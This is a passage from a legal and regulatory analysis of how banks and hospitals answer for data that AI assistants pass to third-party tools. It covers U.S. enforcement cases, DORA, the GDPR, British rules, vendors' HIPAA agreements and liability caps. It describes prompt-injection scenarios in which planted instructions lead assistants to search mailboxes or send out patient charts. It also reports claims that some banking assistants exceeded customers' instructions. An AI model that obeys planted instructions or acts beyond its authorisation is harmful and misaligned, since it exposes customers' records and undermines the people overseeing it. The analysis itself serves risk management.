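The FTC's case against Ascension is the closest to a hidden tool path. Ascension, which analysed mortgage data, hired OpticsML to turn scanned documents into text. OpticsML put the results on a cloud server without a password, exposing the details of more than 60,000 people for a year. The FTC acted against Ascension but not OpticsML, alleging that Ascension had never properly checked whether the vendor could protect the data. An assistant that sends loan files to a document-reading tool creates much the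 same arrangement, and a lender that hadn't examined the tool's operator would face the same problem under the Safeguards Rule.

Morgan Stanley's two penalties arose from the same discarded equipment. The movers sold devices that still held customers' data, and some ended up on an internet auction site. According to the SEC, about 15 million customers were affected. The OCC's part of the case is more useful for tool connections, because the OCC faulted the bank for failing to assess the risk of subcontracting. A bank is open to the same criticism if the builder of its assistant quietly adds a search company, and pointing out that its contract was with the builder would not help much.

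In the Capital One case, an intruder used a misconfigured firewall to request login credentials from the cloud server. The credentials gave access to far more storage than the firewall needed, and data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada leaked. An attacker who plants an instruction misuses an AI assistant's access in much the same way. The OCC penalised Capital One but not Amazon, which supplied the cloud service. A bank that gave an assistant too much access could likewise be penalised, while a model vendor whose service worked as described might not be.

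The New York cases are smaller but closer to everyday software. PayPal's engineers changed an existing data flow to give more customers their tax forms, which exposed Social Security numbers to people who had broken into accounts. PayPal had not trained the team in its process for such changes. A bank that lets a product team add a connector without a security review makes the same mistake. At Healthplex, one employee fell for a fraudulent email, and that employee's mailbox held more than a decade of messages. Anyone who connects an assistant to a mailbox like that accepts, perhaps without realizing it, the risk that a planted instruction could make the assistant search all of it.

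The car insurers' quote tools filled in forms with driving licence numbers fetched from outside data suppliers, and criminals collected the numbers by typing in names. The tools returned more data than the customer needed, and Lin and colleagues measured the same fault in assistants. The insurers had to pay, although no one showed that a supplier had done anything wrong.

### Assistants that bank customers connect themselves

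A customer may also give a personal assistant access to an account, often by handing over a password. The assistant's builder then works for the customer, so the bank's duties about vendors generally don't apply if records leak through one of the assistant's tools. Similarly, a hospital is not liable for an app that a patient chose. The builder is subject to FTC enforcement for unfair or deceptive conduct, and to the Safeguards Rule if its business amounts to a financial activity. Collecting a customer's account data from several banks probably qualifies, but it is less clear that running a general-purpose chatbot that happens to read a bank statement does.

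In October 2026 several large banks began closing this route. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not allow outside assistants to log in or make transactions, but customers can still grant read-only access through some data-sharing services. Bank of America is limiting access until it works out who is liable for payments that an AI system authorises. JPMorgan Chase has blocked some services that let customers share login details, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The article also cites an Axios report that some assistants appeared to exceed customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify that report.

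The banks also have a commercial motive. According to Albu, they have told regulators that assistants could move idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. The security concern still holds, because a shared password lets an assistant do everything the customer can do. Read-only access at least keeps a planted instruction from moving money, but it would not stop the assistant from sending the account history elsewhere.

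In October 2024 the CFPB issued an open-banking rule that would have required banks to share account data with companies a customer authorised, and limited what those companies could do with it. Banks sued, the CFPB decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky stopped the agency from enforcing it in the meantime. By August 2026 the White House was reviewing a new proposal (Berry, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*, 2026). The proposal was expected to lift the ban on banks charging for access (PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*, 2026). Experts cited in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) predicted that either the banks or the technology companies would sue, depending on the fees.

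Until that ends, a customer's protection depends on which route the assistant uses and what its builder has promised. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect assistants to test the limits of consumer protection law. One likely dispute is over payments. Under the federal rules on electronic transfers, a customer who gives another person permission to use an account generally bears the loss if that person exceeds that permission, until the customer tells the bank to stop allowing that person's transfers. The rules use the word "person", and a court would have to decide whether that covers an assistant or the company behind it.

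## European Union and British rules for financial firms that rely on technology suppliers

American rules on vendors vary by the type of firm and who licenses it. In the European Union, one law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to most of the financial sector, including banks, insurers and investment firms, since January 2025. Britain, which had already left the EU, still relies on older outsourcing rules but has since added a regime for the technology companies on which many financial firms depend.

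### How DORA controls suppliers

Under DORA, a company that supplies digital services to a financial firm is an *ICT (information and communication technology) third-party provider*. Article 28, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), requires a firm that uses such providers to "at all times, remain fully responsible" for complying with DORA and financial law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2022) gives final responsibility to the firm's management body, usually its board. Directors must know enough to assess technology risk, and the firm must have a way to tell them about planned changes to its suppliers.

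Before signing a contract, a bank must investigate the supplier, check that it meets appropriate security standards and consider whether the bank already depends on it too heavily. The bank must also decide whether the service will support a *critical or important function*, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with financial law.

Article 30 prescribes what the contract must contain. Every ICT contract has to cover:

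- the service itself, and the standard the supplier must meet
- the countries where the supplier will provide the service and process data, with advance notice of any change
- how the supplier protects data, and how the bank gets them back if the supplier fails or the contract ends
- help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand
- cooperation with the bank's supervisors, and the bank's rights to terminate

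If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier, and provide a transition period for the bank to move to another supplier. The supplier must test its contingency plans and warn the bank of developments that could seriously affect the service.

The clause on countries could cover some hidden tool paths. If the assistant builder in the bank case promised to process data only in Ireland and Germany, a new tool that sends account histories to a server in Brazil would breach the contract. Sending them to a search company's server in Frankfurt would not breach this clause, because it restricts only where data is processed.

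A further EU regulation from 2025 covers subcontracting only for services that support a critical or important function. The supplier must notify the bank of material changes to its subcontractors. It can make them once the bank approves or the notice period ends without an objection. If the supplier makes them despite an objection, the bank can end the contract.

The bank keeps a register of all its ICT contracts. It must give its supervisor the register on request and report on new arrangements at least once a year.

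### Which companies in the bank case belong in the register

In the bank case, suppose the bank serves its EU customers through a subsidiary in Dublin. Whether DORA treats a company as a provider depends on whether it supplies ICT services. Mondaq's *European Commission clarifies definition of ICT services under DORA* quotes the definition, which covers digital and data services that a company provides through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis".

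| Company | ICT third-party provider? | In the subsidiary's register? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant builder | Yes | Yes |
| Company that hosts the customer database and supplies the connector | Yes | Yes |
| Model vendor, if the bank buys the model directly | Yes | Yes |
| Model vendor, if the builder buys the model | Yes, as a subcontractor | Only if it underpins a critical or important function |
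| Developer of a free connector | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Operator of a free public tool | Arguable if the assistant uses it regularly | Probably not |

The fourth row matters most, because in the bank case the builder hires the model vendor. The official template for the register includes subcontractors only if they effectively underpin a service that supports a critical or important function. The bank could reasonably decide that answering questions about charges is not a critical or important function, since customers can still telephone. The model vendor would then be missing from the register even though it receives an account history with nearly every request. DORA's test depends on how much the bank needs the function, and a bank may have little need for a function that handles very sensitive data.

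The GDPR makes up for some of this. The bank has to authorise every sub-processor, however unimportant the service, so its data protection staff should know the model vendor's name even if the register omits it. If separate departments keep the register and the list of sub-processors, the bank may never notice that they differ.

The template includes software licences among the types of service, so a connector that the bank licenses from a supplier belongs in the register. A free connector from a public marketplace may fall outside it, because the developer has promised the bank nothing and may not provide any continuing service. But it is still software on the bank's systems, and Article 8 requires a bank to identify all its software and hardware and to update its inventories after every major change. If the connector links to an old banking system, Article 8 also requires a risk assessment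 before and after making the connection. A bank that followed these rules would have found a package like postmark-mcp on its machines, although it might not have noticed that an update had started copying emails.

A free public tool, such as a currency converter or a search page, is the hardest to classify. It might count as a service provided on an ongoing basis if the assistant sends it 500 requests a day, but hardly if it sends only one. Even then, the tool might not belong in the register, which covers contracts, because using a public web page may not create one. If the assistant clicks to accept the tool's terms, the bank could be worse off, because it might then have an ICT contract without the clauses that Article 30 requires.

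Some tools fall outside these rules because they are financial services. According to a European Commission answer published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, a digital service does not count as an ICT service if it is inseparable from a regulated financial service and the company does not offer it on its own. If the assistant calls a payment company's tool to trace a transfer, the bank may therefore not need to list the payment company in the register. The bank must still meet its other duties under DORA, including keeping the customer's data secure.

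### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

DORA also lets EU authorities supervise some suppliers directly. EIOPA, the European Banking Authority and ESMA, which covers securities markets, share this job. They choose suppliers by considering how badly a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how important the firms using it are, how far those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. A supplier can also ask to be supervised this way.

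On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities named the first 19 critical ICT third-party providers. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. The rest include data centre and network companies and suppliers of specialised financial technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

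No specialist AI developer was on the list, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined it by 3 December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December said such companies would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. There is no timetable for adding them. Google and Microsoft are on the list because of their cloud services, through which they also sell language models, so the authorities can presumably examine a model that a bank uses through either company.

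The authorities may also underestimate how much banks depend on model vendors. They began with data from banks' own registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A vendor that reaches hundreds of banks through companies that build assistants would appear in a bank's register only if that bank had classed the assistant's work as critical or important.

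One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each listed supplier. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes, including to security and subcontracting. If a supplier refuses a request for information or an inspection, the lead authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a model vendor with an annual turnover of €30 billion, that is up to about €820,000 a day, or about €150 million over six months.

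The daily penalty neither punishes a leak nor enforces the authority's recommendations. A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it will not, and the authority can publish the refusal. As a last resort, a bank's own supervisor can order the bank to suspend or stop using the supplier. If the bank is large, such an order could be a much greater threat to the supplier than the penalty, but it would also hurt the bank, so supervisors have good reason to avoid it.

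Suppliers based outside the EU are also harder to supervise. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months, but it can still store and process data elsewhere. EU supervisors can inspect its sites abroad only if the supplier consents and the other country does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU control over American cloud companies could therefore be limited, even though some of their EU subsidiaries are on the list of critical suppliers.

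Most of what European supervisors published about AI in 2026 concerned attacks and outages. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a joint statement from July, warns that attackers can use advanced models to find and exploit weaknesses quickly. The banking authority's October guidelines on suppliers deal with the risk that an important supplier suffers an outage or cannot continue, according to Hodge's *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (2026). Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank advised firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks. Mapping would help firms find a hidden tool path, but a fallback supplier would not recover records that had already leaked.

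Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). ECB president Christine Lagarde said that most uses still involved limited autonomy but that assistants were beginning to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies.

### One leak under both DORA and the GDPR

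If the altered connector from the bank case spent six weeks copying the account histories of the Dublin subsidiary's customers, DORA and the GDPR would both apply, and neither law's regulator would lead the whole case. For financial firms, DORA takes priority over the EU's general cybersecurity directive, but it does not displace the GDPR.

Under DORA, the subsidiary would answer to the ECB if it was classed as a significant bank, and to the Central Bank of Ireland otherwise. The supervisor would ask whether the subsidiary had investigated the hosting company, put the required clauses in the contract and controlled changes to the connector. Article 9 requires a firm to ensure that all changes to its systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". The subsidiary would struggle to show that an update that installed itself met this requirement.

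Under the GDPR, Ireland's Data Protection Commission would lead the case if the subsidiary were the bank's main establishment in the EU, and it would work with its counterparts in the other affected countries. It would consider whether security was adequate, and it could fine the hosting company as a processor. A financial supervisor would find it harder to fine the hosting company, because DORA places most of its duties on financial firms.

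The possible penalties also differ. DORA sets no maximum fine for a bank, leaving the amounts to each member state, and allows penalties on individual board members where national law provides for them. It gives customers no right to compensation, so they would have to rely on the GDPR or national law. The GDPR, however, protects only people, so if the connector had copied just the accounts of limited companies and no individuals were identifiable, the leak would be a matter for the financial supervisor alone.

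Two authorities could each fine a firm for the same leak. In *bpost* (2022), case C-117/20, both the sector's regulator and the competition authority had pursued a Belgian postal company. The CJEU accepted that two authorities can pursue the same conduct if clear rules make this foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalty is proportionate. A bank could use the proportionality condition to argue for a lower second fine.

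### The British rules

British rules start from the same principle. Under the FCA's rules, a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for its regulatory duties. Banks and insurers also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises their financial soundness. Its 2021 supervisory statement, SS2/21, explains what it expects when they use outside suppliers.

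Under SS2/21, a bank should assess how important each arrangement is, investigate the supplier, and tell the PRA before entering into a material outsourcing. The contract should cover data security, the location of data, audit, further subcontracting and exit. SS2/21 is guidance on binding rules, so a bank could depart from its details if it met those rules another way.

The PRA defines outsourcing as an arrangement "of any form" in which a supplier does work that the firm would otherwise do itself. This covers the builder in the bank case, because the bank's own staff would otherwise answer the customers. The model vendor does part of the same work one step down the supply chain. A search company may not be doing the bank's work, but under SS2/21 the PRA also expects firms to control material risks from suppliers that fall outside the definition. A British bank therefore has to know that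 a search tool exists, even if nobody would call it outsourcing.

Britain's regime for suppliers began operating on 13 July 2026. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the Treasury named the relevant subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. They must manage risks to their critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers during major incidents. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) adds that they must submit annual self-assessments, and that the Treasury expects to name more companies over time.

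The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England oversee these suppliers jointly. The regulators can make rules for the suppliers, demand information and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. Since January 2026 they have had a cooperation agreement with the EU authorities, which should help when both sides supervise the same cloud company.

The FCA says that oversight under this regime covers only the resilience of the services that a company provides to financial firms, and that firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The regime is better suited to an outage that stops several banks from taking payments than to a tool that leaks one bank's records while every service keeps running. Specialist model vendors are also outside the regime.

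The FCA's November 2026 statement on agentic AI deals more directly with assistants, but it probably leaves the builder in the bank case outside financial regulation. In Britain, the ICO would therefore be more likely than the FCA to contact the builder about a leak.

### Fines for failing to control a supplier

The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of the technology failures that European financial firms reported to third-party suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The most useful penalties for comparison are older than DORA and come from Britain and Ireland.

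| Date | Firm | Regulator | Fine | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Raphaels Bank, UK | FCA and PRA | £1.89 million | Did not know how its card processor would cope with a breakdown |
| June 2022 | BNY Mellon Fund Services, Ireland | Central Bank of Ireland | €10.78 million | Weak control of outsourced fund administration |
| December 2022 | TSB, UK | FCA and PRA | £48.65 million | Poor management of a move to a new banking system, including its suppliers |
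| October 2023 | Equifax Ltd, UK | FCA | £11.16 million | Did not oversee its American parent's handling of British customers' data |

None of these cases involved an AI assistant, but the Equifax case is the closest to a hidden tool path because it concerned stolen data. Equifax Ltd, a credit reference company, had sent data on British consumers to its parent company for processing. In 2017 hackers broke into the parent's systems and accessed the data of 13.8 million people in Britain. The FCA found that Equifax Ltd had not treated the relationship as outsourcing and so had not supervised it properly. Equifax Ltd learned that British consumers were affected about five minutes before its parent announced the breach.

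A bank whose assistant calls an unlisted service makes the same mistake as Equifax Ltd, which sent records to its parent company without recognising that it had a supplier to supervise. The bank may not even know which company received its records.

Two regulators fined Equifax for the same leak. The ICO fined the British company £500,000 in 2018, the maximum under the data protection law in force at the time of the breach. The FCA's fine five years later was more than 20 times larger.

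At TSB, a failed move to a new system in April 2018 left many customers unable to use their accounts. The PRA later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, partly because he had not made sure that TSB obtained enough assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. An executive who approved an AI assistant on the builder's word could be in a similar position, and many British firms rely mainly on their AI vendors' assurances.

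British financial regulators are about as slow as HHS. They fined TSB more than four years after its IT failure, and the FCA fined Equifax six years after the data theft.

### When the assistant reaches a service nobody hired

DORA and the British rules work best when a bank knows its supplier before using it. The bank investigates a named company, negotiates a contract with it and records that contract. The EU authorities then use these records to decide whom to supervise. An assistant can find a document-conversion service on a marketplace and send it a bank statement within seconds, without any of these steps.

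The bank is still responsible to its supervisor for the leak, but the leak will be harder to deal with because the conversion service never agreed to be audited, return the data or help after an incident. The service may be a hobbyist's website in a country whose authorities have no reason to cooperate. Financial supervisors have no obvious power over the service, and data protection regulators may struggle to enforce the law against it.

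A bank that connects an assistant to an open marketplace seems to break DORA before any record leaves the bank. Article 9 requires firms to limit access to data and systems "to what is required for legitimate and approved functions and activities only", and to use technology that prevents breaches of confidentiality. If the bank's software blocks every destination that the bank has not approved, the assistant cannot find its own supplier. The bank could reply that Article 9 mostly concerns who can get into its systems, and that a customer's request made the activity legitimate. That reply is weak, because a customer who asks for a converted statement has not approved the recipient.

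A list of approved destinations protects less when an approved tool calls other services itself. Those calls come from the tool operator's servers, so the bank's network logs would show only the approved tool. DORA requires notice of new subcontractors and audit rights only if the assistant supports a critical or important function. For an ordinary customer-service assistant, the bank would have to negotiate those protections. The GDPR's authorisation rules would still apply along the chain, but the bank could check only what the tool operator let it see.

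## What the vendors' contracts cover and what they exclude

A bank can vet a supplier, obtain every clause that DORA requires and still have a contract that covers only part of the product. A vendor may promise to protect the question a user types into an assistant but promise much less about the web search it triggers, even though the user sees a single answer.

### Microsoft's web search

Microsoft acts as the customer's processor for most of its online services under its data protection addendum. It also offers a business associate agreement (BAA) to customers subject to HIPAA. As of 10 November 2026, Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* exclude its search engine, Bing, including "any use of Bing within a Product", from the addendum. Microsoft's general privacy statement applies instead.

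This affects companies that build assistants as well as those that buy them. On Microsoft Foundry, a builder can rent a model and connect tools to it. The addendum covers the service that runs the assistant, but not "grounding" with Bing, which gives the model search results to base its answer on. Microsoft warns that when a customer uses this feature, customer data "will flow outside Customer's compliance and Geo boundary". If the clinical-software company in the hospital case had built its product this way, patients' details could cross that boundary under terms the hospital had never seen.

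Microsoft explained in June 2026 that Copilot picks terms from the user's request and writes a short search query. Microsoft removes the identities of the user and their organisation before the query reaches Bing, but it does not promise to remove other people's names. In one of Microsoft's examples, a question about what a colleague decided on a shipment becomes a search containing the colleague's name and the subject of the decision. A pharmacist's question about a patient could similarly become a search for the patient's name and disease. Copilot can also draw search terms from a document the user has open.

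Microsoft states that neither the addendum nor its HIPAA commitments apply to these search queries. It describes itself as an independent controller for them, so in a single request it is the hospital's processor for the typed question and a separate controller for the search. Regulators can disregard these labels, but the hospital still has no business associate agreement covering the query.

Microsoft promises to keep the queries confidential and not to use them to improve Bing, build advertising profiles or train its foundation models. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data* (2026) extends similar promises to Copilot Studio, which organisations use to build their own assistants. These took effect in February and cover users who sign in through Microsoft's identity service for organisations. They would apparently not cover an assistant on a hospital's public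 website, where visitors do not sign in. The promises reduce the harm if a query contains a diagnosis, but they do not bring the query under the addendum.

The exclusions also change. The July 2026 version of Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* had no entry for a service called Web IQ, but by November the company had added one, with the same warning about data leaving the customer's boundary. A hospital that reviewed the terms in summer would have missed the new entry.

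### What each BAA covers

Other large vendors publish lists of the features their BAAs cover. The table draws on OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, an Anthropic help page, Google Cloud's list of covered products, and Amazon Web Services' *HIPAA Eligible Services*. "Not listed" means the vendor has no separate entry for the feature, so the customer has to ask whether the BAA covers it.

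| Vendor and date | Web search | Third-party connectors | Memory | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2026 | No | Other companies' terms apply | Not listed | Yes, for stored prompts and answers |
| OpenAI, health care accounts, November 2026 | Yes, using its own index | Feature yes; outside service not automatically | "Shared" yes; "improved" no | Yes, through its compliance interface |
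| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise, 7 November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, in its coding and desktop tools with HIPAA settings | Yes, through its compliance interface; exported copies no |
| Google Cloud, September 2026 | Not listed | Google's connector product yes; third-party applications no | Not listed | Yes |
| AWS, July 2026 | Only as part of an eligible service | Only Amazon's part | Only as part of an eligible service | Only as part of an eligible service |

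None of these vendors takes general responsibility for what happens to records once a connector has passed them to another company. Their terms on web search differ more, and can depend on which account the customer bought. OpenAI's health care accounts search an index that OpenAI keeps, and the company sends no queries to outside search engines such as Bing. For ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, however, OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) forbids patient data in web searches, because the queries may go to outside search companies.

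Coverage also changes over time. In January, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) listed "Memory" as covered, without qualification. By November OpenAI had a newer version, "improved memory", which draws on a user's past chats and which the BAA does not cover. It is off by default, but an administrator who remembered the January list and switched it on could easily assume that the BAA still covered memory.

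Anthropic's coverage depends on when the customer accepted the business associate agreement (BAA). According to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*, a BAA signed before 2 December 2025 for its developer service covers only that service, and the customer needs a new one for Claude Enterprise. Anthropic also sorts features into covered, disabled, and available but not covered. The last group is the dangerous one because staff may use those features without realizing that the BAA doesn't cover them.

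It can be hard to tell where coverage ends. According to Anthropic's help page, customers can use outside tools connected to its developer service through MCP, but those tools are not covered. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, dated 25 November, lists the "MCP connector" as ineligible and states that the service rejects requests that include it. Both may be right if the help page means tools that the customer's own software calls. Either way, the BAA does not cover what the outside tool receives.

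Google's position on search is less clear. Its list covers the platform on which customers run its models, and a customer might argue that this includes search. According to Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise*, the ordinary search feature keeps logs for up to three days, while a separate version for regulated industries stores no customer data. Storing no data lowers the risk but does not remove the need for a BAA. The hospital should ask Google to confirm in writing whether search is covered.

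Amazon has the simplest rule. Every feature of an eligible service is eligible unless Amazon notes an exception. The eligible services include Bedrock, which rents out models, and AgentCore, a platform for running assistants. Customers don't have to check each new feature against a separate list, but they still have to configure the services properly. A covered log may lack the evidence a hospital needs, because Amazon acknowledges that audit logs capture database queries but not the whole series of model inputs and outputs.

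A BAA can also permit more than a hospital expects. Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for clinicians, is covered by Microsoft's BAA. By using it, a customer instructs Microsoft to train and develop the product's AI models on customer data. This data may include PHI, and Microsoft's staff may review it. Microsoft may also de-identify the records and use them for any lawful purpose. A customer who disagrees with these terms has to stop using the product. A software company that resold it to a hospital would need permission for all of this in its own BAA with that hospital.

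### One drug question, contract by contract

Suppose the pharmacist in the hospital case types, "Can Maria Ortiz, who has kidney disease, start this antibiotic while taking a blood thinner?" The question passes through services covered by several contracts before an answer comes back.

1. *Hospital to builder.* The question and the chart reach the clinical-software company under its BAA with the hospital. The protection holds.
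2. *Builder to model vendor.* The builder needs its own BAA with the vendor, and the right account. OpenAI requires a special data-retention setting for its developer service, and Anthropic requires an organisation with HIPAA features enabled. If a programmer sends the chart from an ordinary test account, the protection ends here.
3. *Model vendor or builder to search company.* If the builder uses Bing through Foundry, the addendum stops applying to the query. If it uses Anthropic's built-in search, the BAA covers the feature, but the query may still travel further. Spencer (2026), in *Before You Put PHI Into Claude*, reports that Anthropic sends queries to outside search companies after an automatic filter removes identifying details. If the filter misses "Maria Ortiz", her name reaches a company that has no contract with the hospital. If the builder connects a search company itself, everything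 depends on whether it signed a BAA with that company.
4. *Search result to web page.* The assistant may open one of the pages it finds. The address it requests can reveal part of the question, and the site's owner may keep a record of it. Anthropic leaves this page-fetching feature out of its HIPAA arrangement and blocks it on accounts with HIPAA features enabled.
5. *Builder to monitoring service.* Many software companies copy their logs to another company that helps them find faults. If those logs include the search query, the monitoring company now holds Maria Ortiz's name and diagnosis, and the builder needs a BAA with it. Anthropic makes clear that exported data are the customer's responsibility.

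OpenAI's promise to use its own search index might not help this builder. It covers ChatGPT accounts, which hospital staff use directly, but a software company would normally buy the developer service.

Staff are unlikely to notice the third step. Copilot's chat shows users the exact queries it sent to Bing, but only for 24 hours, and the Copilot pane in Word does not show them. Administrators can search the queries in their logs, but this helps more with investigating a leak than preventing one.

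### Choices and defaults

Vendors argue that customers decide which connectors to install and what the assistant may read. A model vendor cannot realistically sign BAAs with thousands of connector publishers, and it does not know whether a hospital already has one with its own email provider. For customers that handle PHI, OpenAI and Anthropic also turn off many features that their contracts don't cover, so the hospital has to turn them on. In January OpenAI warned those customers that its Agent feature, which can visit websites and use connected tools, increased the risk of planted instructions and exposed data. On this view, a hospital that turns the feature on after reading the warning has made that decision itself.

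Customers reply that the defaults are less protective than this suggests. In most versions of Copilot, web search is on unless an administrator restricts it. Unless the organisation has blocked it, Anthropic lets staff connect outside tools on their own computers through MCP without an administrator's involvement, and its BAA does not cover those tools. To find out what is covered, a hospital may also have to compare product terms, help pages and an implementation guide, and OpenAI cautions that its list may not yet include recent features.

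Spencer argues most strongly for customers, writing that Anthropic's BAA requires them to follow a 14-page guide that Anthropic can revise without telling them. He works for BastionGPT, which sells a competing assistant to health care organisations, so he has an interest in making Anthropic's terms look onerous. However, Anthropic confirms that customers cannot modify the standard BAA they accept online or reverse their acceptance in the settings. A hospital that wants different terms must negotiate with the sales team before anyone accepts the standard BAA.

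The vendors' argument is convincing when a hospital adds another company's connector, but much weaker for Bing, because Microsoft runs both Copilot and the search engine and chose to put the boundary between them. OpenAI's own search index shows that a vendor can keep searches under a BAA, and Microsoft turns web search off by default for some American government customers, so a safer default is possible. This would not excuse a hospital before HHS if its administrators had never checked a published setting, because the hospital is responsible for its own risk analysis.

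### Who pays under the contract

HIPAA sets many of the terms of a business associate agreement (BAA). The vendor must use protected health information only as the agreement permits, protect it, report improper disclosures, bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and return or destroy the records when the agreement ends, if feasible. HIPAA does not require the vendor to compensate the hospital, so any compensation depends on clauses that the two parties negotiate or that the larger one writes.

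A *security warranty* is a promise about how well the vendor will protect the data. Vendors usually word it cautiously. Google Cloud promises "appropriate safeguards designed to prevent" unauthorised use, but it does not promise to prevent that use, so a hospital whose data leaked through a planted instruction would still have to show that the safeguards were inappropriate. Google accepts responsibility for its subcontractors' work as if it were its own, but a connector that the customer installed is not a Google subcontractor.

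Customers also make promises to vendors. In OpenAI's published BAA, which apparently dates from November 2024 and may have been replaced, the customer agrees that all the PHI it sends is the minimum OpenAI needs. If an assistant forwards a whole chart to answer one question, its builder has already agreed that the whole chart was necessary. That agreement would not bind HHS, but it would weaken the builder's complaint that OpenAI had received too much. Spencer describes a stronger clause in Anthropic's BAA, in which the customer guarantees that anything it submits in breach of the guide is not PHI. A contract cannot change whether a diagnosis is PHI under the law, as Spencer points out, but this clause can put a hospital in breach of contract on the day it discovers a leak.

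OpenAI goes further in its March 2026 guide for ordinary Enterprise accounts. A customer that fails to turn off the listed features, which include connectors and web search, is "solely liable" for any resulting breach of HIPAA. Regulators would not have to accept that either, but the clause would make it very hard to recover money from OpenAI.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other side's losses, usually including claims by outsiders. AI vendors offer them, though often for risks other than data leaks. On its Copilot data protection page, Microsoft points customers to its copyright commitment, under which it defends them against certain claims over the assistant's output. About planted instructions, it says only that it helps protect against them. A hospital that wants an indemnity for leaked records will generally have to ask for one.

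Finally, a *liability cap* limits the total the vendor can owe. Many software contracts set it at the previous 12 months' fees. OpenAI's published BAA sets it at $1 million or three times those fees, whichever is greater, and the cap in that clause protects only OpenAI. The BAA also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits for both sides, except for breaches of two sections that consist mostly of the customer's duties, such as keeping PHI out of third-party tools.

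Suppose the hospital pays the builder $240,000 a year. A planted instruction makes the assistant send out all 4,000 charts, and the builder is at fault. The hospital spends $1.5 million on investigators, letters to patients, lawyers and a settlement.

| Term in the hospital's contract with the builder | Hospital recovers | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $240,000 | $1,260,000 |
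| Cap of three times 12 months' fees | $720,000 | $780,000 |
| Cap of $1 million or three times the fees, whichever is greater | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| No cap for data leaks, and the builder can pay | $1,500,000 | $0 |
| Builder excludes liability for the tool that leaked | $0 | $1,500,000 |

With an ordinary 12-month cap, the hospital bears 84% of a loss that was the builder's fault. That share could be higher early in the contract. If the cap counts only fees already paid and the claim arises after two months, the hospital recovers $40,000. A fixed minimum cap like OpenAI's therefore matters most to new or small customers.

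These amounts also depend on the whole loss counting as direct. Lawyers often dispute whether the cost of notifying patients is a direct loss or an indirect one that the contract excludes. The hospital can avoid that argument if the contract lists these costs and requires the builder to pay them.

The builder has the same problem with its model vendor. Suppose the vendor caused the leak, but its contract caps its liability at 12 months of fees, and the builder pays $60,000 a year. If the builder owes the hospital $1 million, it can recover only $60,000 from the vendor and must cover the other $940,000 itself. A small company may not have that much, and a high cap in the hospital's contract is worth little if the builder is insolvent. Hospitals therefore often ask for proof of insurance, and they should check that the policy does not exclude losses caused by AI.

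### Clauses that name the tools

Most standard clauses predate assistants. HHS's 2013 sample BAA provisions bind a vendor's subcontractors but have no terms on software that chooses its own tools. The European Commission's 2021 standard clauses for controllers and processors are somewhat better suited. They can include a list of approved sub-processors and a fixed notice period for changes to it. If the processor becomes insolvent, the controller can end the sub-processor's contract and order the sub-processor to erase or return the data.

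A hospital could adapt these ideas to an assistant's tools with terms like the following:

- A schedule names every tool, the company that runs it, the fields it may receive, and the BAA or other contract that covers it.
- Any new tool stays off until both sides add it to the schedule, even if it arrives in an automatic update from the model vendor.
- The builder records the full input of every tool call and gives the hospital those records on request.
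- A tool call that results from a planted instruction counts as a security failure by the builder, not as an instruction from the hospital.
- The higher liability cap for data leaks applies to every tool that the builder switched on.

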